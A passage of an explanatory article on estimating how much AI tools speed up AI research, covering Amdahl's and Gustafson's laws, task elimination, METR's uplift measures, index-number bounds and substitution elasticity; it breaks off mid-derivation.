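# Task elimination and task acceleration in estimates of AI research speedups

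## What an estimate from time shares assumes

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. It includes choosing what to try, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI tools now do a fair amount of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into its codebase as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

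An AI research speedup is the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research. Forecasters want the number because faster AI research would bring better AI sooner, which could speed up the research again. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives this feedback loop as the reason many experts care when AI research becomes fully automatic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), adds that acceleration could bring both dangerous capabilities and benefits sooner, and leave institutions less time to respond. Companies also have internal decisions that depend on the figure. Anthropic watches for a doubling of its pace of progress, and in April 2026 it judged itself "well short" of one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks Anthropic's staff productivity has probably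 more than doubled, but that its overall progress, which also depends on computing power, has not.

When a company uses AI everywhere, nobody can observe how fast its research would go without AI. So most people estimate the speedup task by task. They list the tasks researchers do, find the share of working time each one takes, guess how much faster AI makes it, and add up the time left.

### The arithmetic

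Suppose a project takes T hours, and a share s of those hours goes to a task that AI makes b times faster. The other work still takes (1 − s)T hours. The faster task now takes sT/b. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/b)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967, and engineers mostly use it to work out how much faster a program can run with extra processors. As b grows, s/b shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a limit of 1/(1 − s), because the project still needs the hours that the tool does not affect.

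With several tasks, the denominator becomes the sum of each share divided by its own speedup, and a task that AI doesn't speed up gets a speedup of 1. Wikipedia's *Amdahl's law* gives an example with four parts that take 11%, 18%, 23% and 48% of the time and have speedups of 1, 5, 20 and 1.6. The whole runs only about 2.2 times faster, because the part that takes 48% of the time has a speedup of only 1.6.

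The same reasoning appears throughout the debate about AI and science. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, imagines a hundredfold speedup of literature review and hypothesis generation in a project where those tasks take 5% of the timeline. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of about 1.05 for the whole project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic described its own situation as a textbook case, because Claude produces more code and human review of it has become the constraint.

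Consider an invented research project that takes 40 hours of human time.

| Task | Hours before AI | Share | Hours with coding four times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| Writing code | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| Reviewing and handing over | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| Getting help with infrastructure | 6 | 15% | 6 |
| Watching runs | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| Analysing results | 4 | 10% | 4 |
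| Reporting | 2 | 5% | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 100% | 28 |

The project now takes 28 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.43. If coding took no time, the project would still take 24 hours, a speedup of 1.67. Making coding instant rather than four times faster therefore adds rather little to the overall speedup.

The speedup per task is also an unreliable input. In a February analysis of time savings in coding-agent transcripts, METR (2026) warned that people use agents only where they expect them to help, so the measured speedup comes from tasks that favour AI. Asking people directly has problems too, since developers in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Even if the speedup for every task were correct, the total could still be badly wrong, because the sum depends on four further assumptions.

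### Four assumptions in the sum

The estimate assumes that the list of tasks is complete and stays the same. Lists are often incomplete. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, and seven of them brought up studying other people's research. The invented project leaves this out. If reading adds 10 hours that AI does not shorten, the total is 50 hours before AI and 38 after, so the speedup drops from 1.43 to 1.32 and the ceiling from 1.67 to 1.47. Leaving out work that AI does not speed up always makes the estimated speedup too high. It is harder to know in advance whether the list will stay the same. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo that sums up key findings, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways of communicating with each other. Chan and colleagues expect some tasks to grow as well, with people spending more time verifying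 that experiments were sound.

An estimate from time shares assumes that each project needs the same amount of each task as before. Amdahl's law applies only to such a fixed workload. Computer users who get more processors tend to take on larger problems, and for them Wikipedia recommends Gustafson's law, which allows the problem to grow and gives a less pessimistic answer. Researchers also seem to take on more work when they get AI tools. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

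Code output gives a sharper test of the fixed workload. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that every project needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. If coding then took no time at all, researchers could at most double their number of projects, and therefore their amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that a strictly fixed proportion is impossible on these figures. It could hold only if coding filled at least 87.5% of working time before AI, or if most of the new code is padding. Some of the code probably is padding, but Kwa's admittedly rough allowance for wordier code lowers the factor of 8 only to about 4.4, which is still far above 2. A serious estimate therefore has to let the mix of work change, and it needs a figure for how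 easily one kind of work can replace another (economists call this the elasticity of substitution).

An estimate from time shares assumes that tasks follow one another, but the researchers Owen interviewed moved back and forth between tasks, and an odd result during coding could set off a small investigation. Hours of labour can still be added up in any order, provided that no hour counts twice. But suppose the researcher in the invented project watches runs while writing code. The project then takes 36 hours before AI, not 40. With coding four times faster, it takes 24 hours, a speedup of 1.5. Speeding up coding further would save no time, because the runs still need 4 hours of watching.

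The speedup in calendar time is smaller still, because a list of human hours leaves out the time machines take. If work on the invented project also stops for 60 hours while experiments run, the elapsed time falls from 100 hours to 88, a speedup of only 1.14. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists the time experiments need to run among the potential bottlenecks. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) records how AI research agents spent their elapsed time. In six runs on a set of mathematics problems, waiting and having work graded took 76–91% of it. People can do something else while they wait, so these percentages do not carry over to human researchers.

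An estimate from time shares assumes that people spend as much time on a task as it requires. Six hours of getting help with infrastructure might be half an hour of work and a long wait for an answer. A time sheet does not separate the two, and removing the wait would save most of the six hours without anybody working faster. People also sometimes give a task less time than it deserves. Some Anthropic staff reported spending more time on tasks once Claude helped with them. Part of that time went to cleaning up after Claude, but some people were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would previously have dropped. A task's share of the hours also does not measure its importance. Six of Owen's eight participants stressed how much planning matters to a project, yet their descriptions suggest that it takes little dedicated time.

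### Acceleration, elimination and merging

The assumption of a fixed list deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a group that rebuilds its work around agents can save time in ways that a list of speedups does not show. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing, running and correcting code.)

Task acceleration means the same task gets done in less time. Task elimination means nobody does the task anymore because the rebuilt process does not need it. Merging means several steps that people once did separately, with handovers between them, become one step with one check at the end.

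Amdahl's law can represent elimination without any change. An eliminated task takes zero hours, so b is infinite and the term s/b is zero. Estimators go wrong when they choose b by asking how well AI performs each task and enter 1 where AI does not perform it. That value is correct for a task that people still have to do by hand, but b should be infinite for a task that is no longer part of the process.

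Researchers spend 6 hours of the project getting help with infrastructure. If the group gives its coding agent a standard way to launch jobs, and the questions researchers used to bring to the infrastructure team no longer come up, those 6 hours disappear. A task-by-task estimate still counts them, because AI still can't do the task of getting help from a colleague. With coding four times faster as well, the project takes 22 hours and the speedup is 1.82. This is above the ceiling of 1.67, which assumes that the other 24 hours of work remain.

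Merging steps requires one more calculation. Dividing the total old hours of the merged steps by the hours of the new step gives a single b for their combined share. If writing code (16 hours) and reviewing and handing over (4 hours) become one step of 5 hours, half of the project runs four times faster. The project then takes 25 hours, a speedup of 1.6, compared with 1.43 from accelerating the coding alone.

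Surveys can similarly miss these savings. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may not report gains from automating a task once they stop thinking of it as part of their job. A questionnaire about how much AI helps with each activity gives them no good way to report savings from an activity they no longer do.

### A current list of tasks

Epoch AI's taxonomy of June 2026 is the most detailed public starting point for the list of tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher is too vague to help. The first task it lists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

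Epoch AI's replacement has six categories and more than sixty tasks, which its staff compiled from earlier literature and brainstorming. OpenAI has since sorted its agents' output by the same categories and gives short definitions of them. The invented project fits into these categories roughly as follows.

| Category | What it covers | Hours in the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on or continue, and where resources go | 4, together with Design |
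| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | (see Decide) |
| Build | Code and datasets | 20 (writing, reviewing and handing over) |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | 10 (infrastructure help, watching runs) |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 4 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 2 |

Each category divides further. "Run", for instance, splits into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware clusters healthy, and keeping models in service reliable, each with its own tasks. Epoch AI's staff split a task in two wherever AI could plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This is a sensible rule, because a single average speedup for a task that is half trivial and half very hard hides the hard part, which will limit the overall speedup.

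The taxonomy also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction; at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. They are not speedups, so turning a 3 into a value of b takes a further guess. The scale has no rating for a task that has disappeared, although Epoch AI says that a list drawn from human workflows could completely miss the work that matters if AI systems make progress by some other route.

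What the taxonomy does not supply is time shares.

### Published time shares

Nobody seems to have published a logged time budget for human researchers at any major AI company. Owen called for one in 2024 and suggested screen recording. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues still listed software for this as something to build. Their proposed program would classify what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, sitting in meetings and reviewing AI output, then report the mean and median share of time spent on each. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and staff may well object on privacy grounds.

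In the meantime, estimators use rougher figures. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic assumes that researchers spent 50% of their time coding before AI. Kwa describes this figure as "roughly the median of what people I ask find reasonable", admits to substantial uncertainty about it, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Owen's interviews contain a few offhand numbers. Owen asked participants what it would mean for their work if an agent could implement and run well-defined experiments. One said it would automate 60% of their time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". These answers would cap the speedup at 2.5 times and, if the second means three days out of sixty, about 1.05 times. The gap must partly reflect real differences between jobs and partly different ideas of what counts as a well-defined experiment, but eight participants are too few to tell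 how much each contributes. A third participant guessed that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, which is easy to mistake for a share of all working time.

Larger surveys have not yet supplied the missing data. Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, and recalled a figure of 28% for a year earlier. These figures measure how widely people use the tool, but not s, which is how long a task took before the tool arrived. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how they divided their work time by activity, but its May report does not give the shares. The question was hard to answer. By far the most common fault in the responses was a logically impossible allocation of work time, even though METR flagged people only when the lowest reading of their answers added up to 150% or more. The sample also drew heavily on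 METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) gives approximate hours for a 10-day study of AI-written exam questions, about 80 hours in all. Framing the research took 10% of the time, evaluation design and statistics 15%, and engineering and operating the pipeline 52.5%. These shares come from a project in which agents already wrote all of the content, but the standard form of Amdahl's law requires shares from before the speedup. In the invented project, coding falls from 40% of the time to 14% (4 hours out of 28) once it runs four times faster. Using 14% in the formula with b = 4 would give a speedup of 1.12, when the true figure is 1.43.

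Until somebody publishes logged time shares from before and after, it makes sense to run any estimate with several values of s. If coding becomes four times faster, the overall speedup is 1.29 with a coding share of 30%, 1.6 with 50%, and 2.1 with 70%.

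## Choosing which speedup to estimate

The invented project contains the same tasks with and without AI, so it has a single speedup, 1.43. But most people change which tasks they do when they have AI tools. Someone who finishes in one day what would have taken three days without AI may not be three times as productive, because some of that work may not have been worth doing if it took that long.

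In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note from May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity. In the note, "old tasks" are the tasks of a typical day before AI, and "new tasks" are those the same person chooses once AI is available, including any done without it.

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the old list. It equals the hours the old list takes without AI, divided by the hours it takes with AI.
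- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the new list would take without AI. The division is the same, but with the new list.
- Uplift in value is how much more valuable the output of the same working time is, once people may choose different tasks.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

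| List | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 8 | 6 | 1.33 (+33%) |
| New tasks: 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 12 | 8 | 1.5 (+50%) |

Uplift in value depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. For illustration, METR defines value as the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

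The gap between these measures widens quickly with a larger speedup. Suppose a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, while a document takes one hour throughout. With the same formula for value, the engineer again does best by giving four hours to each, so the day's output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 of each. The old tasks take 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, and the new tasks take 24 hours without AI and 8 with it. Uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks (METR's +67%, +124% and +200%). Two people who agree on all the facts about this engineer could therefore report different speedups because they chose different measures.

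### Why uplift in value lies between the other two

The order holds for any numbers if the engineer picks the most valuable mix of tasks that fits into the day, and if doing more of every task by the same proportion raises value by that proportion.

In the example where pull requests become twice as fast, the old list takes 6 hours with AI. In 8 hours, the engineer could therefore finish a third more of everything on it, which would be worth a third more. The engineer chose 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead, so that choice must be worth at least as much, and the uplift in value is at least 1.33.

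Without AI, the new list would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in the old 8-hour day. The engineer chose to write 4 documents and 4 pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new list. The new list is therefore worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old one.

For the general case, write O for uplift on old tasks, N for uplift on new tasks, and V₀ and V₁ for the value of a day's work before and after AI. With AI, the engineer could complete the old list O times over in a day, so V₁ ≥ O × V₀. Without AI, a fraction 1/N of the new list fits into a day, so V₀ ≥ V₁/N. Together these give

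O ≤ V₁/V₀ ≤ N

Economists have used this result for a century to measure inflation. It comes from a 1924 paper by the Russian economist A. A. Konüs, which *Econometrica* published in English in 1939. *On the problem of the purchasing power of money* (Diewert and Zelenyuk, 2023) explains that Konüs compared the least a household must spend to reach the same standard of living at old and new prices. Nobody can observe that amount directly, but a statistician can compare what the household's old basket of goods costs at both sets of prices (the Laspeyres index), or do the same for its new basket (the Paasche index). *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) gives short proofs that the two indexes bound the true change in the cost of living. The proofs have the same form as the argument about the engineer, who spends hours on tasks as a household spends money on goods. In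 METR's example, the Laspeyres index is 6/8 and the Paasche index is 8/12, and their reciprocals are the speedups of 1.33 and 1.5.

Diewert also recommends taking the geometric mean of the two indexes (the square root of their product) as a compromise when they are not too far apart. For METR's engineer, this gives 1.41 with the twofold speedup and 2.24 with the fivefold one. Both match the uplift in value exactly, but only because of the formula METR uses for value.

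### When the order fails

The assumption about proportions is fairly strong. Diewert says the evidence contradicts it for households, which don't increase all their purchases at the same rate as they get richer. It probably isn't quite true of researchers either, since someone with twice the hours would be unlikely to write twice as many status updates. Without this assumption, there is no single uplift in value. The old list still gives a minimum for the factor by which AI cuts the time needed to match the old day's value, and the new list gives a maximum for the corresponding factor at the new day's value. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, shows that these two factors are equal when value grows in proportion.

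The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised METR's assumptions about value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, METR's economists conceded that they had simplified but said their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. Konüs's work gives them some support, because it shows that even without proportional growth, the true index lies between the other two for some standard of living between the old and the new.

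A bigger worry is that people may choose their tasks badly. METR notes that people choose tasks based on how much they think AI helps, and that they may spend time on a tool now to be faster later. Either could reverse the order of the uplift estimates. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and writes 6 documents and 4 pull requests in the 8 hours. Those tasks would take 10 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.25, below the 1.33 on old tasks. Uplift in value is 1.22, lower than both. Such mistakes are plausible, given how far the developers in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated the effect of AI on their own speed.

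Task elimination can also make the speedup exceed the upper bound. In the version of the invented project where nobody needs infrastructure help any more and coding is four times faster, the project takes 22 hours. Without AI, the researchers' present steps would take 34 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.55. But the same project used to take 40 hours, so an hour of work now produces 1.82 times as much. The bound fails because those 34 hours of steps would not have finished the project before AI, when somebody still had to sort out the infrastructure. An estimator can avoid the problem by listing results, such as a finished experiment, instead of steps. The comparison is then 40 hours against 22, whether the list is of old tasks or new ones.

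### Earlier and later time shares

Estimators seldom have a full list of tasks with hours for each. They usually have the share of time spent on one kind of work and the speedup for that work. Which uplift they get depends on whether the share is from before or after researchers started using AI.

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, so it gives uplift on old tasks when the accelerated work's share of time is measured before AI. METR's engineer spent half the day on pull requests before AI, so the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 if AI makes that work twice as fast and 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.67 if it makes it five times as fast, as before.

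A share s from after AI describes the new list instead. If that list takes T hours with AI, the sT hours of accelerated work would take b times as long without it, and the rest would take the same time as now. The result is

uplift on new tasks = (1 − s) + s × b

The engineer still spends half the day on pull requests, so this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Both match METR's figures.

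This is Gustafson's law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) presented it to explain results from Sandia National Laboratories, where three engineering simulations had run 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work could not run in parallel, and Amdahl's law gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares. Gustafson argued that people with a bigger computer choose a finer grid or more time steps until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait, much as METR's engineer still works an 8-hour day. The formula then uses the time the larger simulation would have taken on one processor, even if nobody would have waited that long.

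*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) argues that the two laws are really one, and that they appear to conflict because people mix up the two kinds of share. In Shi's example, a program running on ten processors spends 40% of its time on parallel work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. Putting 40% into Amdahl's law gives 1.6, which is wrong because that law needs the share of time on a single processor. If the run takes 10 seconds on ten processors, it would take 46 seconds on one, and 40 of those, or 87%, would be parallel work. With 87%, Amdahl's law also gives 4.6. Likewise, in the invented project, the later coding share that gave the wrong speedup in Amdahl's law gives the correct 1.43 in Gustafson's formula.

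Shi's conversion works only if the list of tasks stays the same. For METR's engineer with the twofold speedup, it turns the later 50% share of time spent on pull requests into 67%, because the new list would take 12 hours without AI, 8 of them on pull requests. But the engineer's actual share before AI was 50%. Once people have changed their tasks, no conversion of later shares recovers the uplift on old tasks, so the estimator needs shares from before AI.

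### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when AI greatly reduces the time needed for something people rarely did before. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft by a METR economist, compares this to a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so measured by their old spending, they gain almost nothing. If they now spend 1% of their income on things made of gold, those purchases would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so measured by their new spending, they look twice as rich.

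METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. The name comes from an example in Cunningham's draft, in which AI lowers the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota and leaves other car prices unchanged. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac benefits, but by less than the original difference in price, which they had been unwilling to pay.

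Cunningham's example is a literature review. Suppose a researcher spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT to produce reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Gustafson's formula gives an uplift of almost 2, as if the researcher did 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day. If the researcher wrote no reviews before, the uplift on old tasks is 1. Cunningham guesses that the true gain in such cases is much less than a doubling. The geometric mean of these two bounds is about 1.4 however valuable the reviews are, so it is not much use when the bounds are this far apart.

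Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They call the change in value modest, because someone who had built essentially no apps before cannot have valued them very highly relative to the effort. In their model, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain from such work by an arbitrarily large factor.

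The same reasoning can narrow the range. Earlier tools had already reduced the time needed to build an app, and the author still did not build any, so an app must be worth less than the time it would have taken with those tools. This limit is much tighter than the months an app would have taken by hand. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or adding an artificial delay of a few minutes to each task and seeing which ones they drop.

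Not all new work is a Cadillac task. An experiment that a team had wanted to run for years, and had almost found time for, may be worth nearly all the hours it would once have taken. Anthropic found that staff would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, but that figure includes both kinds of work and doesn't show how much there was of each.

### Shifts inside a task category

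METR's criticism of an economy-wide estimate suggests that using time shares from before AI does not avoid this problem. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each piece of work took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, a fivefold speedup. They matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET, had Claude estimate how much time each occupation spends on each task, and weighted the results by wages. This gave a potential rise in US labour productivity of 1.8% a year for ten years.

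In METR's summary of the calculation, Claude is regularly used in about 11% of tasks, weighted by wage, and makes them five times faster. A formula that holds the share of time on each task constant then gives a total gain of roughly 17%. METR thinks this figure is probably too high, although the weights describe old tasks, which might suggest it is too low.

Its reason is that an O\*NET task is really a group of tasks. One group that METR mentions begins "Prepare invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". A request such as "Given this source material, can you write a memo?" may well be five times faster with Claude, but this may not be true of everything the person used to write in that group. If people shift towards the documents that Claude writes well, the total time they spend on the group can stay the same.

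Suppose an office worker used to spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week writing delicate letters, which AI doesn't help with. The worker now spends 3 hours on these letters and 1 hour on summaries that would have taken 5 hours by hand. Letters and summaries together still take 10% of the week, and the speedup measured from the worker's chat logs is fivefold. Anthropic's method applies that speedup to the full 10% and estimates a gain of about 16%. But no letter takes less time than before, so uplift on old tasks is zero. The new week would take 44 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 10%, and the estimate exceeds both bounds.

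Windfall Trust finds METR's examples unconvincing. It argues that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish, and that O\*NET tasks are already fine-grained enough. This argument seems fair for a translator whose texts are all much alike. It is less persuasive for a group of tasks that ranges from invoices to financial statements, and estimates of AI research often use even broader categories. "Writing code", for example, covers both a core training system and a chart that one person looks at once.

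When Anthropic revisited the estimate in January 2026, it accounted for Claude's failures, which lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. It also tried different assumptions about how easily people move between tasks within an occupation, but it still gave each O\*NET task a single speedup, so it could not detect a shift in what people do within a task. To detect one, an estimator has to find out what people used to do under that task and how much faster those particular things have become.

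### Greenblatt's definitions

Ryan Greenblatt draws similar distinctions, under other names, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's tests and risks) mentioned a fourfold productivity uplift among staff. Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant, and distinguished four possible meanings.

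Serial labor acceleration, which is uplift in value, is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI, at everything from coding to meetings, to be as productive as they are with it. Under METR's formula for value, the engineer would have to work 1.41 times faster without AI to match the effect of the twofold speedup. Kwa instead defines researcher uplift as output after AI divided by output before, but the two definitions agree when value grows in proportion to work.

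A commenter on the Redwood Research post called this measure better than some others but not ideal, since even sped-up staff would write less code than ordinary staff with AI. For example, METR's engineer would write between five and six documents and the same number of pull requests at 1.41 times normal speed, but four documents and eight pull requests with AI. This difference doesn't matter for an estimate of value, because the two days' work only has to be worth the same.

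Parallel labor acceleration is the factor by which a company without AI would have to multiply its staff, adding people of similar skill and knowledge, to be as productive as it is with AI. It also measures value, but in extra people. Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration much less useful than a serial one of the same size. This makes sense, since ten people can't finish ten consecutive steps in the time one step takes. The same benefit from AI will therefore usually be a larger number on the parallel measure.

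Current work acceleration is how much longer the company would have taken to do last week's work without AI. It is uplift on new tasks, so it includes the full time that Cadillac tasks would have taken without AI.

The fraction of work done by AI, such as the share of code it writes, matches none of METR's measures. Uplift in value would still be between 1.33 and 1.5 if AI wrote every line of the engineer's eight pull requests but each took half an hour of the engineer's time. Another comment at Redwood Research quotes Greenblatt's guess that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are probably less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

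The choice of meaning matters a good deal for forecasts. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for serial labor acceleration at Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55. In Greenblatt's rough model, the speedup in algorithmic research is labor acceleration raised to the power 0.55, computing power is fixed, and algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. A true serial acceleration of 4 would then make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, while an acceleration of 1.55 would make it only about 1.2 times as fast.

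### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much sooner can a team finish work it planned before AI? | Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| How much more is the same working time worth? | Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

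Uplift on old tasks is the right figure for a fixed piece of work, such as repeating a known experiment. A team that wants to know how far it would fall behind its current commitments if it lost its tools needs the uplift on new tasks.

A forecast of AI progress requires an estimate of uplift in value, which is hard to observe. Some researchers ask people for it directly, as METR did in its 2026 survey of technical workers. Without such survey data, the estimator should calculate uplift on old tasks from earlier shares and uplift on new tasks from later shares, and report the two results as a range. If the range is narrow, the geometric mean can serve as a single estimate. If it is wide, the estimator should find out which new tasks account for the gap and what people would have given up to get them done before AI.

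## Letting time move between tasks

Uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Where it falls depends on how readily people swap one kind of work for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, e. If AI makes coding 1% quicker relative to other work, people do about e% more coding relative to other work. When e is 0, they keep the two in the same proportion however quick coding becomes. When e is very large, they spend nearly all their time on the quicker work, even if its advantage is small.

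### The CES formula

To get from an elasticity to a speedup, an estimator needs a production function, which is a formula that turns amounts of work into an amount of output. The usual choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For an amount F of the work that AI speeds up and an amount G of all other work, it is

Y = (w × F^r + (1 − w) × G^r)^(1/r), with r = (e − 1)/e

Y is the value of the output, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of the faster work. Y is a kind of average of the two amounts, F and G. When e is very large, r is close to 1 and this is an ordinary weighted average, so plenty of F can make up for a lack of G. As e falls, the smaller amount counts for more, and at e = 0 it alone determines Y.

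Cunningham assumes that people divide a fixed number of hours so as to get the most value. At the best division, the last hour of each kind of work adds the same value. It follows that a speedup of b multiplies the ratio of time on the faster work to time on the rest by b^(e−1). If e is below 1, people move time away from the faster work, because they soon have enough of it. If e is above 1, they move time towards it. Putting the best division back into the production function gives

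output after / output before = ((1 − s) + s × b^(e−1))^(1/(e−1))

where s is the faster work's share of time before AI. The result is what METR (2026) calls uplift in value.

When e = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At e = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as e approaches 1 the result approaches b^s. In this case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the time shares never change. As e grows without limit, people end up spending all their time on the faster work and the result approaches b.

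Suppose AI makes some kind of work five times faster. The gains below come from Cunningham, and the shares in the third column follow from the same formula.

| e | Gain if the work took 10% of time before AI | Its share after AI in that case | Gain if the work takes 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 2.2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 8.7% |
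| Infinite | 400% | 100% | Impossible |

The order reverses when the 10% share is measured after AI. If e is 0, work that takes 10% of the time after a fivefold speedup took 36% before, so the speedup saved a lot of time. If e is 2, the work took only about 2% before, and people have since moved time towards it. If e is infinite, people would spend all their time on the faster work, so a 10% share after AI can't occur. An estimator who doesn't know whether a share was measured before or after AI therefore doesn't know whether a higher e should raise or lower the answer.

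These gains include the benefit of moving time between tasks. If researchers had to keep every task at its old number of hours, an elasticity of 0.5 would give a gain of 8.7% instead of 12%. The 8.7% is the same gain that Amdahl's law gives. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies Amdahl's law with a harmonic average of task speeds, which corresponds to e = 0.5 in the production function. This is right if the hours on each task are fixed, but if people can move their hours, Amdahl's law requires e = 0.

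### Hulten's theorem and large speedups

For a small enough speedup, e hardly matters. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, implies that a small percentage improvement in one task raises output by that percentage times the task's share of working time. If a task takes up half of the working time and becomes 1% faster, output rises by about 0.5%. Moving a few minutes between tasks makes almost no difference, because the last hour spent on each was already worth the same.

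Cunningham's figures show that Hulten's rule is more reliable for small speedups than for large ones. For a speedup of 1.1 on half the time, the rule gives 5%, and the CES formula gives between 4.8% and 5.0% for any e from 0 to 2. For a fivefold speedup on 10% of the time, the rule gives 40%, which is correct only if e is 2. The answer also depends on how the estimator words the speedup. Describing "five times faster" as "400% more per hour" gives 40%, while describing it as "80% less time" gives a time saving of 8%.

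The rule fails because the share changes as the speedup grows. If e is below 1, people move time away from the faster work, so each further improvement applies to a smaller share of their time. Jones gives an extreme case, using shares of spending instead of time. If machines account for a third of a research budget, a 1% improvement in them speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. But with an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast.

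Someone with enough data can apply Hulten's theorem in steps. Suppose that coding took 40% of the time at first, 32% once it was twice as fast, and 25% once it was four times as fast. The average share was 36% during the first doubling and 28.5% during the second, so the overall speedup is 2 to the power of 0.36 + 0.285, or about 1.56. This calculation doesn't require a constant elasticity. It roughly follows Cunningham's advice for large time savings, which is to trace how the time people spend on a task changes as it gets faster and measure the area under that curve.

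### Working out e from two time shares

Most estimators will be lucky to have shares from two dates, but that is enough to calculate e if it is constant. Write s₀ for the share before AI and s₁ for the share after. Since a speedup of b multiplies the ratio of times by b^(e−1),

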